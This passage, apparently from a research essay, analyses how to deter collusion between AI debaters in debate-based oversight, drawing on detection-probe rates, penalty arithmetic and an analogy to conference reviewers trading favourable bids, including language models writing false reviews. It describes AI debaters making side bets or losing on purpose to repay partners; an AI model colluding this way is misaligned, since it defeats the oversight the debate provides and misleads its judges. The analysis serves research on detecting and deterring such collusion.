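According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, collusion is deterred when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Agreeing to split a prize of 10 evenly gives each debater a gain of 2. If a test catches 38% of such bets, as the best probe did for Llama on unfamiliar tasks, a penalty of about 5.3 is enough. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest debater then loses about 0.05 per contest on average. If the test catches only 5%, the penalty has to be 40, and an honest debater loses 0.4. A penalty of 40 is four times the prize, so the debater would need to have a large deposit or many future contests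 at stake.

A deal that depends on future dealings collapses when the chance of detection exceeds a threshold. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) calculates this threshold for reviewers at computer science conferences. Reviewers "bid" by stating which papers they would like to review, and no money is involved. Some find partners on social media and trade favours, rather than side bets, by bidding on each other's papers and promising high scores.

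As with an unenforced side bet, the partners have a reason to keep their promises only if they expect to deal with each other again, here at later conferences. Let *b* be the value of an inflated review, *δ* the weight that a reviewer gives to the next round, *e* the effort of writing a convincing false review, *k* the cost of using up a bid, *ρ* the chance that a bid succeeds and *F* the penalty. The arrangement can last only if the chance *d* of detecting each inflated review satisfies

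*d* ≤ (*δb* − *e* − *k*/*ρ*)/*F*.

For example, let *b* be 10, *δ* 0.8, *e* 1, *k* 0.5, *ρ* 0.5 and *F* 50. The threshold is then (8 − 1 − 1)/50, or 12%. Raising the detection rate from 2% to 4% would catch more people but leave the arrangement worth keeping. An increase from 10% to 13% would cross the threshold, and the arrangement would no longer be worth keeping. If a language model writes the false review and *e* falls to zero, the threshold rises to 14%.

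Xing and Brian also simulated 20,000 reviewers with differing incentives. Collusion collapsed at 7.9%, below the 11.3% threshold given by their formula. As more reviewers colluded, they competed for the same assignments and became easier to detect. Both figures depend on assumptions about payoffs that no conference publishes, so they do not show where the threshold lies in practice.

Assigning papers partly at random also helps, because it lowers *ρ* in the formula. If *ρ* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example, the threshold drops from 12% to 4%. In the simulation, random assignment cut the success rate of the most effective colluders from 67.3% to 31.1%, while the honest assignments kept 96.8% of their original match quality.

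Randomness also makes it harder for the partners to trust each other. A reviewer whose partner did not get the paper cannot tell whether the partner was unlucky or never bid. The partners could agree to end the arrangement after a set number of failures in a row. Before randomisation, a limit of three to five failures discouraged cheating and kept the risk of punishing an honest partner below 10%. Afterwards, keeping that risk below 10% required a limit of at least seven, but discouraging cheating required a limit of at most five, so no limit worked.

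If debaters repay favours by losing on purpose, an unpredictable judge would make it harder for them to tell whether a partner kept the deal, since a partner that won might still have tried to lose. But an unpredictable judge also gives honest debaters less reason to work. And the unpredictability doesn't hide cheating if the debaters settle in money, because each can see whether the other has paid.
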